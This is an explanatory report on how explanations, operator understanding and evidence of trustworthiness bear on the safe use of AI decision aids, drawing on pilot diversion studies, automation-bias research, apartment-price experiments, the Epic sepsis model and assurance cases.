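# Explainability, understandability and trustworthiness in the safe operation of AI systems

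## How an explanation can affect the safety of a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on decisions where a mistake can injure someone, such as which drug order to question or where to land an aircraft in trouble. In many of these settings, a person called the operator receives the system's output and then acts on it, checks it or overrides it. The deployer is the organisation, such as a hospital or an airline, that puts the system to use and is responsible for how people use it. Affected persons, such as patients and passengers, are the people the decision is about or who bear its consequences.

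An explanation is information that tells a person how or why a system produced an output. It can be a list of the factors that most influenced the output, a coloured cell in a table or a few sentences of text. Explanations are often seen as a safety feature. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues in its series *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that human operators must be able to interpret machine learning systems for those systems to fit safely into high-stakes institutions. This is plausible because an operator who can see why a system recommends something should be better placed to notice when the recommendation is wrong. But several steps lie between the system and the result, and each can fail.

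How well a system performs depends on the conditions, and tests and service records provide evidence of its performance. An explanation gives the operator some of that evidence and some of the reasons for the particular output. The operator understands the explanation and trusts the system, each to some degree, and then either relies on the output or does not, which affects the outcome.

A system is trustworthy if it performs as required under stated conditions and there is evidence that it does. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes it as the expectation that the system will help the person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is an act that an observer can record, and trust does not always lead to it. For example, a pilot may trust an aid but have no time to switch it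 on.

### Choosing a diversion airport

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned one, for example after a technical failure, a medical emergency or bad weather. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022) describes two decisions for the crew, first whether to divert and then where to go. Choosing an airport takes time because information about the weather, the runways, the state of the aircraft and the airline's preferences reaches the cockpit through separate systems. Niermann, Küls and colleagues, in *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, cite research in which the decision took up to 20 minutes. At 840 kilometres an hour, an aircraft covers about 280 kilometres in that time, so an airport within reach at the start may be out of reach by the end. The researchers' prototype, from the German Aerospace Center, runs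 on a tablet in the cockpit, evaluates 16 categories of information and proposes three airports. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a simpler aid of the same kind with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator.

The simpler aid gives each airport a subscore on every criterion, such as the fuel left on arrival, and adds the subscores up with weights that the researchers tuned by hand. An unmet criterion lowers an airport's score more than a comfortable margin raises it. The aid doesn't use machine learning, but it has so many criteria that a pilot can hardly tell which ones decided the ranking. The formula has no term for traffic. In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport and the aid ranks nearby Hanover first. Hanover is also the usual alternate for other flights bound for Hamburg, and it filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The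 fault here is in the system itself, which leaves out the most important factor. The German Aerospace Center's prototype does weigh airport and airspace capacity.

Evidence about such an aid is hard to gather. Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no inherently right answer, so developers tend to compare the aid with pilots. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* reports on models trained on pilots' answers to an online survey, which the researchers expanded to 7,140 labelled scenarios. A high score on such data would show that a model agrees with pilots' stated preferences, but not that the preferred airport is safer. Niermann and colleagues themselves note that people favour airports ahead of the aircraft even when the best one lies behind. Evidence can also come from conditions that differ from those in which the aid is used. *Artificial intelligence,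 bias and clinical safety* warns that usually reliable medical software may continue to produce results, confident but wrong, when its input is unlike its training data.

The explanation in the simulator study consisted of yellow cells for criteria that an airport barely met and red cells for criteria that it failed to meet. Several good alternatives to Hanover, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Pilots who weren't shown the colours dismissed the wet runways in a short comment or never mentioned them. Many pilots who were shown the red cells found them hard to ignore, even though they judged the runway condition harmless. The cells correctly showed that the runways did not meet the aid's criterion, but they made a minor problem look serious.

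Pilots misunderstood the aid, or could have, over simpler matters than how its formula worked. Only three wondered why it gave a certain recommendation and four how it weighted the criteria, but 17 of the 32 wanted to know exactly what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. A pilot who guesses wrong about the reserve will misjudge how long the aircraft can stay in the air, however well the aid justifies its ranking.

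Trust usually comes from experience with easy cases. Niermann and colleagues want pilots to try the prototype in ordinary flight so that they have good experiences with it before an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues began with a scenario in which their aid performed well. The danger is that people will extend trust built on routine cases to a case unlike them. Pilots may not correct for this on the spot. Those consulted for *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* demanded guaranteed trustworthiness and refused to adjust their trust during an emergency.

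The simulator study measured reliance in four groups of eight pilots. One group saw the table of airports with no AI features, one saw recommendations with coloured cells once the emergency began, one saw coloured cells throughout the flight but no recommendations, and one saw coloured cells in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing beyond what the table showed. Even so, six of the eight pilots who had only the emergency recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. In the other two groups, four and three pilots did so.

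The numbers are small, so the sixfold difference has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.92 to 39, and the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The comparison also slightly overstates how well the pilots without AI did, since only five of the seven who avoided Hanover gave traffic as a reason. Every recommendation in the study came with coloured cells, so the effect of the explanation cannot be separated from that of the recommendation.

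The outcome depends on more than the crew's choice. A crew that reaches Hanover and finds it full has to pick another airport with less fuel left. If a controller turns the crew away early, the same poor choice delays the flight by only a few minutes. The pilots in the simulator announced their decisions but did not have to carry them out, so the study measured reliance but not the effect on safety.

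### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two kinds of bad reliance, and researchers still use their terms. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of real faults and on 1 per cent of flights without one. If one flight in 10,000 has the fault, crews will hear about a hundred false alarms for every true one, and they will learn to ignore the alarm. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.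 A user can doubt a system without disusing it, and the doubt may be justified. In Dao et al. (2015), 35 airline pilots who tried a diversion recommender found it not very transparent and did not always trust its first recommendation.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which the automated cue replaces a careful search. This can lead to an omission error, where the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, or a commission error, where the operator follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both types of error with software that warns about drug orders. The software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent when it was correct and raised them by 86.6 per cent when it was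 incorrect. Participants whose software failed to warn them missed 28.7 per cent more errors than participants who had no software.

The label "overreliance" can hide what people actually do. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a route planner that treated weather forecasts as certain. In one case the software favoured a route between two severe thunderstorms. Of the ten pilots whose version suggested routes automatically, four chose this one, as did three of the ten who could ask for routes and one of the ten who had to sketch their own. Yet nine of the ten in the automatic group had worked out other kinds of route in detail. Several rejected the western alternative because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, saw nothing else plausible and fell back on the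 computer's first suggestion. Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label for this behaviour. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, a study with 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots, found that an early recommendation influences how people assess the situation itself.

Removing the suggestion also has drawbacks. In another of the 1994 cases, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose a detour that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who sketched routes had never looked at the winds. All ten pilots who received automatic suggestions took the better side of the storm.

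### One safety measure among several

An explanation prevents harm only if it leads someone to act differently while there is still time. Other measures do not have to meet this condition. The German Aerospace Center's prototype normally proposes only airports where the aircraft can land within the limits set by the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline, and this filter protects the crew even if they never read an explanation. A feed of traffic data would have prevented the Hanover problem. Fuel reserves and a controller's warning can limit the damage after a bad choice.

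In many decisions an explanation doesn't affect the outcome, because the crew would have followed the aid's correct recommendation or rejected its wrong one without it. An explanation helps when it stops a crew from following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a correct one. It does harm when it leads a crew to follow a wrong recommendation they would have rejected, or to reject a correct one they would have followed.

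Checking a recommendation also takes time. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who received a recommendation only once the emergency began took on average 82 seconds longer than pilots who had followed the aid's hints beforehand. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pilots having to verify a recommendation they were less prepared for, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.073).

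### Operators, engineers and affected people

People want explanations for different purposes. A flight crew wants to know within minutes whether to go to Hanover. The engineers who maintain the aid and the investigators who examine an incident want to know why it ranked Hanover first. They can spend weeks rerunning the case and reading the formula, and what they learn protects later flights. A passenger who lands in the wrong city may also want reasons, and perhaps grounds for a complaint. CSET's examples of this last purpose are a job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit.

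An explanation that serves one of these groups may be useless to another. The full list of weights would help the engineer but overwhelm the crew. Affected people often never see the output that harmed them. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. Operators are the main concern below because they are the ones who can still act on an explanation before the harm occurs.

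### More trust without better error detection

Designers often want an explanation both to win the operator's trust and to expose the system's mistakes. Niermann and colleagues write mostly about trust. They expect that pilots who understand the prototype's recommendations will trust them and decide faster. Some of its features could also help pilots find mistakes. Pilots can check the source and age of every item of data, and they can compare an airport of their own choice with the system's top two. But Niermann and colleagues report evaluations only of the interface, the workload and the fit with pilots' own thinking. They describe no trial in which the prototype proposed a bad airport and the crew had to notice.

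An explanation can reduce the number of bad decisions and still increase total harm, as some invented figures show. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Without an explanation, crews reject 18 of the right ones and follow 5 of the wrong ones, which makes 23 bad decisions. With an explanation that makes crews trust every recommendation more but leaves them no better at telling right from wrong, they reject only 9 of the right ones but follow 8 of the wrong ones. Bad decisions fall to 17, but if following a wrong recommendation does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, total harm rises from 68 units to 89. A questionnaire about trust would show an improvement whether or not total harm rose.

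## Explainability and understandability

Explainability is a system's capability to supply explanations. Understandability is the degree to which a particular person, in a particular task, can grasp how the system behaves well enough to act on it. Engineers can build explainability into a system before anyone uses it. An operator can still receive a correct explanation and not know what to do with it, because understandability also depends on what the operator already knows, what they have to decide and how much time they have.

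Suppose a hospital has software that scores each patient's risk of sudden deterioration from 0 to 100. It multiplies each of 40 measurements by a weight and adds up the results, and a nurse can open a page that accurately lists every weight. During a night shift, a patient who looks unwell has a score of 12. To find out why the score is so low, the nurse would have to convert each measurement to the model's scale, multiply it by its weight and compare the 40 products, which nobody on the shift has time to do.

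Even a nurse who did the sums could miss why the low score is unreliable. The patient takes a beta-blocker, which slows the heart, and heart rate has one of the largest weights, so the slow pulse lowers the score. The listed weight is correct, but the list contains nothing about the drug. One sentence telling the nurse not to rely on low scores for patients on beta-blockers would be more useful than the whole page.

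Suppose that another ward uses the same software without the list. Its nurses spend two weeks practising on recorded cases. For each case, they guess the score, then see the real score and what happened to the patient. By the end they can guess most scores to within a few points, and have noticed that patients on beta-blockers often score low shortly before collapsing. They understand the software well enough for their work, even though it shows them no reasons. European aviation guidance also recognises that operators gain some of their knowledge of a system in training.

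Understanding of this kind is limited by the cases it is based on, and a software update can make it out of date without any sign on the screen. People also fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people who get no explanation expect an AI system to decide much as they would. A nurse who would allow for the beta-blocker may therefore assume that the software does too.

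### Conflicting definitions

Researchers don't agree on what transparency, interpretability, explainability and understandability mean. In *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021) found that each of the four terms had at least one published definition that amounted to how well people can understand the system.

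Verhagen and colleagues' framework separates what the system does from what the user knows. Transparency means that the system discloses facts about itself, such as its goals, its decisions or its intended users. Explainability means that it clarifies how those facts are connected, answering "how" and "why" as well as "what". Verhagen and colleagues call both active, because the system carries them out, and objective, because they do not depend on the user's state of mind. Interpretability is how far users can work out a meaning for themselves from what the system discloses. Understandability is how far they know the disclosed facts and the connections between them. These two are passive and subjective, because they describe users' knowledge, which varies with their background.

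The framework yields three classes of system, which Verhagen and colleagues illustrate with a robot that searches a collapsed house alongside a human rescuer. A robot that discloses nothing is incomprehensible. If it announces that they should search the kitchen, it is interpretable, since the rescuer can guess that it has detected something urgent there. If it adds that its sensors show two trapped people, it is understandable. When a robot is only interpretable, the rescuer can guess wrong. For example, a rescuer who hears only that the robot will save children first might conclude that the area has many children and few adults, when the robot is following a norm that children are the most vulnerable.

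The framework is useful for designers because it separates what they can change from what they have to measure. It fits the two wards less well because it defines understandability as knowledge of things that the system has disclosed and clarified. The software on the second ward clarifies nothing, so it would count as interpretable at best, no matter how well the nurses could predict what it would do.

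Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in the widely used survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define understandability in a way that allows for those nurses. They call a model understandable if a person can grasp its function without an explanation of its internal structure, and they say this depends on both the model and the skills and goals of its audience. They define explainability as the details and reasons a model gives to make its functioning clear to a certain audience. Verhagen and colleagues treat transparency as an activity, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a property of models that people can understand without further help. Verhagen and colleagues criticise them for defining interpretability twice within a few paragraphs, first as how far a model makes sense to an observer and then as an ability to explain.

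A sharper conflict arises with *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US standards agency NIST. Broniatowski treats explanations and interpretations as two kinds of mental representation in the user. An explanation is a detailed account of the mechanism that produced an output, and it mostly suits technical staff who want to fix or improve the system. An interpretation is the simple meaning of the output for someone with a decision to make. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected an irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

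This nearly reverses the order in the rescue example, where Verhagen and colleagues treat interpretation as the guesswork people do before they get an explanation. Broniatowski treats interpretation as what the decision-maker needs, while the explanation may be detail they can do without. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) still complain that people often conflate the two, and they set out to measure each separately.

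The international standards bodies have not removed the ambiguity either. Their 2022 general AI vocabulary defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand, without specifying which humans. The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is more specific. It lists the objectives of separate groups, including users, developers, auditors and the people whom a system's output concerns, and it treats the audience's expertise as one of the properties of a need for explanation. It also covers how to develop, evaluate and deploy an "explainability component", which implies that explainability is something a team can build.

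These differences matter to a hospital that asks its supplier for an explainable system, because the supplier could meet the contract under one definition but not another. The page of 40 weights helps to make the software explainable under Verhagen and colleagues' definition, even if the nurse can't understand it. Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, the software is explainable to an engineer who has to debug it but hardly to the nurse. In Broniatowski's terms, the page may give the engineer an explanation but doesn't give the nurse an interpretation.

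From here on, explainability refers only to what the system can supply, as in the Delft framework of Verhagen and colleagues. Understandability refers to what a particular operator can grasp and use, from any source, including training. "Interpretable" describes only a model simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Faithfulness is a separate matter and refers to whether an explanation is true of the system.

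### How to test understanding

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that it is hard to measure objectively whether someone has understood an explanation. Counting a model's parameters is much easier, and developers often do it to show that they have simplified the model. But the count does not measure whether a user, such as a nurse, understands the explanation, which has to be judged by what the user can do.

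One way to test how well a user can simulate the system is to give her a new patient's record, ask what score the software will produce, and compare her answer with the real score. Another is to ask how the score would change if the patient's breathing rate rose from 16 to 28 breaths a minute and everything else stayed the same. The second test identifies people who guess scores well because they know patients, but who don't know which measurements the software responds to.

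She can also name the conditions in which the score is likely to be wrong, which requires knowledge of medicine as well as of the software. A nurse may know how many points a slow pulse takes off the score and still not realise that a slow pulse is not reassuring in a patient on beta-blockers. That nurse would pass both prediction tests but still accept the software's mistake.

A fair test also needs cases where the software disagrees with good nursing judgement. If Yang and colleagues are right that people expect a system to decide as they would, a nurse could pass a test made up only of cases where the two agree without having learned anything about the software.

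Verhagen and colleagues point out that objective tests of this kind are scarce. They suggest a method that Sanneman and Shah adapted from research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. Researchers stop a simulated task at random moments and ask the operator questions such as which room the robot will search next and why. This shows what operators know during the task, which may be less than they know in a classroom. However, if the robot has just displayed its reason, a correct answer to a "why" question may show only that the operator read it, not that they understood it.

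Many studies ask people how well they understand the system. This is quick, but people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one works, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell after people tried to write the explanations. They called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for knowledge of facts and procedures, and strongest for things with visible mechanisms. A display that reveals the parts of a model might therefore make operators feel that they understand more than they do, although results for household devices may not apply to risk scores. Asking operators to explain the system before they rate their understanding would make the ratings more accurate.

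### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output are also better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms.

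In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the model used either two of those facts or all eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. This gave four groups of about 250, and a fifth group worked without a model. The two-fact formula was easy to follow, since each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. The researchers built the models so that both versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. Any difference between the groups on those apartments therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

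After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw the model's prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The team's 2021 paper of the same title gives the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test.

| What participants saw | Average error in guessing the model's prediction | Average gap between their own estimate and the model's |
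|---|---|---|
| Two facts, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Two facts, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight facts, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Eight facts, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People who saw the short formula were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the long one were the worst, so a visible formula does not guarantee understanding. The long formula gave the total number of rooms a negative weight because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. The weight was correct, but the researchers suspect that it confused some participants or looked like an error.

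Better prediction did not lead to better use of the model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have gained by following it more closely. Those who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-fact model with its formula hidden. They did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and apartment prices cut to a tenth. The other main results held.

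The last two apartments in the test had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it far too high, at about $1.5 million, because they added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the apartment's size. People who could see a formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not (p = 0.003). The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models also overpriced. The groups with a visible formula made larger errors on this apartment than the groups with a hidden one, and people without a model did better than people with one.

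This result is odd because the fault was visible to anyone who read the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself, and that people stuck to a number they had already written down. Those who could predict the model well had written down its excessive price as their guess. Those who could not see the formula guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, much as Yang and colleagues' theory would predict. This mistaken assumption may even have helped them, because the model's high price then surprised them.

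Two further experiments tested these ideas. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. Seeing the formula then no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no earlier guess to stick to. Those who saw the formula still corrected the mistakes less than those who did not. The difference was no longer significant when a message in red pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the message improved estimates overall. This supports the idea that people failed to notice the strange layout, although the researchers did not directly measure what people paid attention to.

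### Understanding as a safety measure

The experiments contradict the assumption that someone who can predict a system will also notice when it is wrong. They do not show that understanding a model is harmful, because the researchers varied what people saw, and those who saw the long formula predicted the model worst but were still in the groups that corrected its mistakes less. A person who has learned the price per bathroom expects the model to value the strange apartment at $1.5 million, and sees $1.5 million on the screen. To reject that price, they must also consider what a third bathroom is worth in a very small home. A hospital that checks only whether its nurses can predict the risk score could certify nurses who would accept a low score for a patient on beta-blockers.

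The participants were laypeople who earned a flat fee, lost nothing by a bad estimate, and worked with only one simple kind of model. A nurse knows far more about patients than most participants knew about New York property, and has more reason to be careful. But expertise may not be enough. The 2021 paper cites work by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools made to help them understand models.

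A more direct test is to plant mistakes among ordinary cases and count how many the operator catches, as well as how many correct outputs the operator rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every mistake. Prediction tests can still help explain why an operator missed something. A nurse who expected the low score needs to learn more about when it is misleading. If the score surprised the nurse, who accepted it anyway, the nurse may have had too little time or trusted the system too much.

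The visible formula did help the researchers a great deal. They could see from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartments accordingly. Unlike the participants, they had time and a reason to look for a weakness. Engineers can search a model in the same way before it enters service and give operators a short warning about what they find. In the fourth experiment, the researchers knew which apartments needed a warning because they had invented them. A hospital would have to find out for which patients its software makes similar errors, and some of those patients will appear only after the software is in use.

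## Trustworthiness: what makers must show and disclose

A supplier that calls its risk score trustworthy makes a claim about how the software will perform, and a hospital can check that claim only if it is specific. For example, a hospital can test the claim that, on adult general wards, the score flags at least 80 per cent of the patients who collapse within 12 hours and raises at most five false alarms for each true one.

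How trustworthy the software seems to a nurse depends on other things, such as the screen layout, the supplier's reputation and the last few cases. Suppose one version makes an error on 1 per cent of patients and another on 5 per cent. A nurse who used the worse version for 20 patients would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors. In practice she would learn even less, because she often wouldn't hear what happened to patients who moved to another ward.

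### Two lists of properties

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which names seven requirements. In 2023, NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, which names seven properties of trustworthy AI. The two lists overlap a good deal.

| Property | NIST framework | EU expert group | What an operator can observe |
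|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | Valid and reliable | Part of technical robustness and safety | Single errors, if the outcome becomes known, but not the error rate |
| Safety and security | Safe; secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety | Near misses and outages, but not hidden weaknesses |
| Openness about the system | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency; accountability | Whether an explanation appears and makes sense, but not whether it is true |
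| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance | Almost nothing |
| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | An odd result for one person, but rarely a difference between groups |
| Human control | Not a separate property | Human agency and oversight | Whether the override works and leaves enough time to act |
| Wider effects | Not a separate property | Societal and environmental well-being | Almost nothing |

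NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for everything else on its list. The expert group does not, but it makes human oversight a separate requirement. NIST covers human oversight in its advice on how organisations should manage risk.

Explanations and controls are the parts of a system that an operator can best judge, but both can be excellent even when the system's predictions are little better than chance. NIST warns that a transparent but inaccurate system is as undesirable as an accurate but opaque one. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy figure, although NIST asks organisations to demonstrate validity and to record how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of development.

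### What a clean test supports

A test result applies to an operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which testers have shown how the system performs. For a risk score, the domain might be adults on general wards with vital signs measured in the past four hours.

Suppose that the maker runs the system on *n* independent cases from this domain and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

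(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* With 3,000 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. The confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in 20 such series of runs would be clean. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

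Measuring how often rare failures happen therefore takes a very large amount of testing. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

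The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, that the testers notice every failure and that the software stays the same. If the 3,000 runs are ten readings from each of 300 patients, and the software tends to fail on all of a patient's readings or none, the test has little more than 300 independent cases and supports a bound of about 1 per cent. If the testers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles. An update to the software restarts the count unless the maker can show that the old results still apply.

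The mix of patients in the test also matters. Suppose that the test covers 3,000 different patients and 1 per cent of them take beta-blockers, the drugs that caused errors in the risk score described earlier. The test then includes only 30 such patients, so the bound on their failure rate is 3/30, or 10 per cent. The maker could truthfully report an overall failure rate below 0.1 per cent even if the software failed on one in twelve patients who take these drugs. The test left out children, so it supports no bound on the failure rate for them.

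### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built into its software a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, but outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

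Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The following counts come from their published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
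| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. When it raised no alert, the patient was free of sepsis 95 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 93 per cent of all stays that were free of sepsis. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not already treated with antibiotics in good time.

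Such results are often summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents, while Wong and colleagues found 0.63. When they also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the timing of the predictions, and a prediction made after onset is less useful to a nurse.

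Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. A hospital can choose another threshold, but this only trades missed cases against false alarms and does not change the AUC. Retraining the model on local data could improve the AUC, but the hospital would then need evidence for the retrained model.

Later studies mostly confirmed the problem. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 in nine hospitals of a single network, so a good result in one hospital does not carry over even to others in the same network. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) again found an AUC of about 0.62 at Michigan. The AUC fell to around chance when they removed predictions made after clinicians had begun to act on their own suspicions of sepsis. The model had apparently learned in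 part from what clinicians were already doing.

By contrast, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a benefit in one trial, which randomised 598 emergency patients whom the model had flagged. For one group, the alert went to the doctors and pharmacists, and these patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other. A weak predictor can evidently still help if the alert makes a pharmacist act sooner. But the trial took place in one emergency department with pharmacists assigned to respond, so it does not show that the model would help on a ward where nobody has that job.

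Epic overhauled the model in 2022. According to the news outlet STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. The poor results from Michigan and the favourable results of the antibiotic trial both apply to the old version, so neither shows whether the new one works.

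### Evidence from service

A hospital has to keep checking a system after starting to use it, because conditions change. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because it raised too many spurious alerts among patients with COVID-19. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that across 24 US hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent as the pandemic began, while the number of patients fell by about a third. This rise showed that conditions had changed and that the change needed investigating. It could not by itself show whether the model had become less accurate, because some patients with severe COVID-19 do have sepsis.

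A system's accuracy in use is harder to check than the number of alerts it gives. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers before anyone diagnoses sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. A monitoring team that counts every such case as an error will underrate a useful system. The team can avoid this problem by comparing wards that receive the alerts with wards that do not, as the antibiotic trial compared patients, but this means withholding the alerts from some wards.

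Incident records are better at revealing new kinds of failure than at measuring how often failures happen, because ten reports a year could come from 1,000 uses or from a million. The records also leave out failures that no one noticed, and an operator who over-relies on a system is unlikely to notice its mistakes. No number of months without an incident can prove that a system is safe for a certain group of patients, though a single well-investigated incident can disprove it.

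### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that starts with a claim about a system in a given setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The offshore oil, rail and defence industries have used safety cases for decades. In England, the health service's standards require one from the maker of a clinical IT system and another from the organisation that deploys it.

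For the risk score, the main claim could be that nurses on adult general wards can use it without unacceptable risk to patients. This holds only if the score flags enough of the patients who are about to collapse, if staff have time to respond to the alerts, and if somebody notices when the score gets worse. A validation study could support the claim about accuracy, and a trial on the wards could show whether staff respond in time. The argument must also include reasons why the evidence applies to this hospital. An assurance case for the Epic model in Michigan would have needed reasons to expect results from three other health systems, some of them five years old, to hold there, and writing down that step would have exposed the gap in the argument.

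An assurance case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had missed the hazards that led to the fire. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe tends to gather evidence that it is. Reviewers can counter this by looking for evidence against each claim.

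Explanations help in that search. If an explanation of the Epic model showed that an order for antibiotics raises the score, a reviewer would doubt the claim that the model warns clinicians before they suspect sepsis. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) studies a model for taking patients off ventilators and concludes that explanations can provide valuable evidence but cannot establish safety alone.

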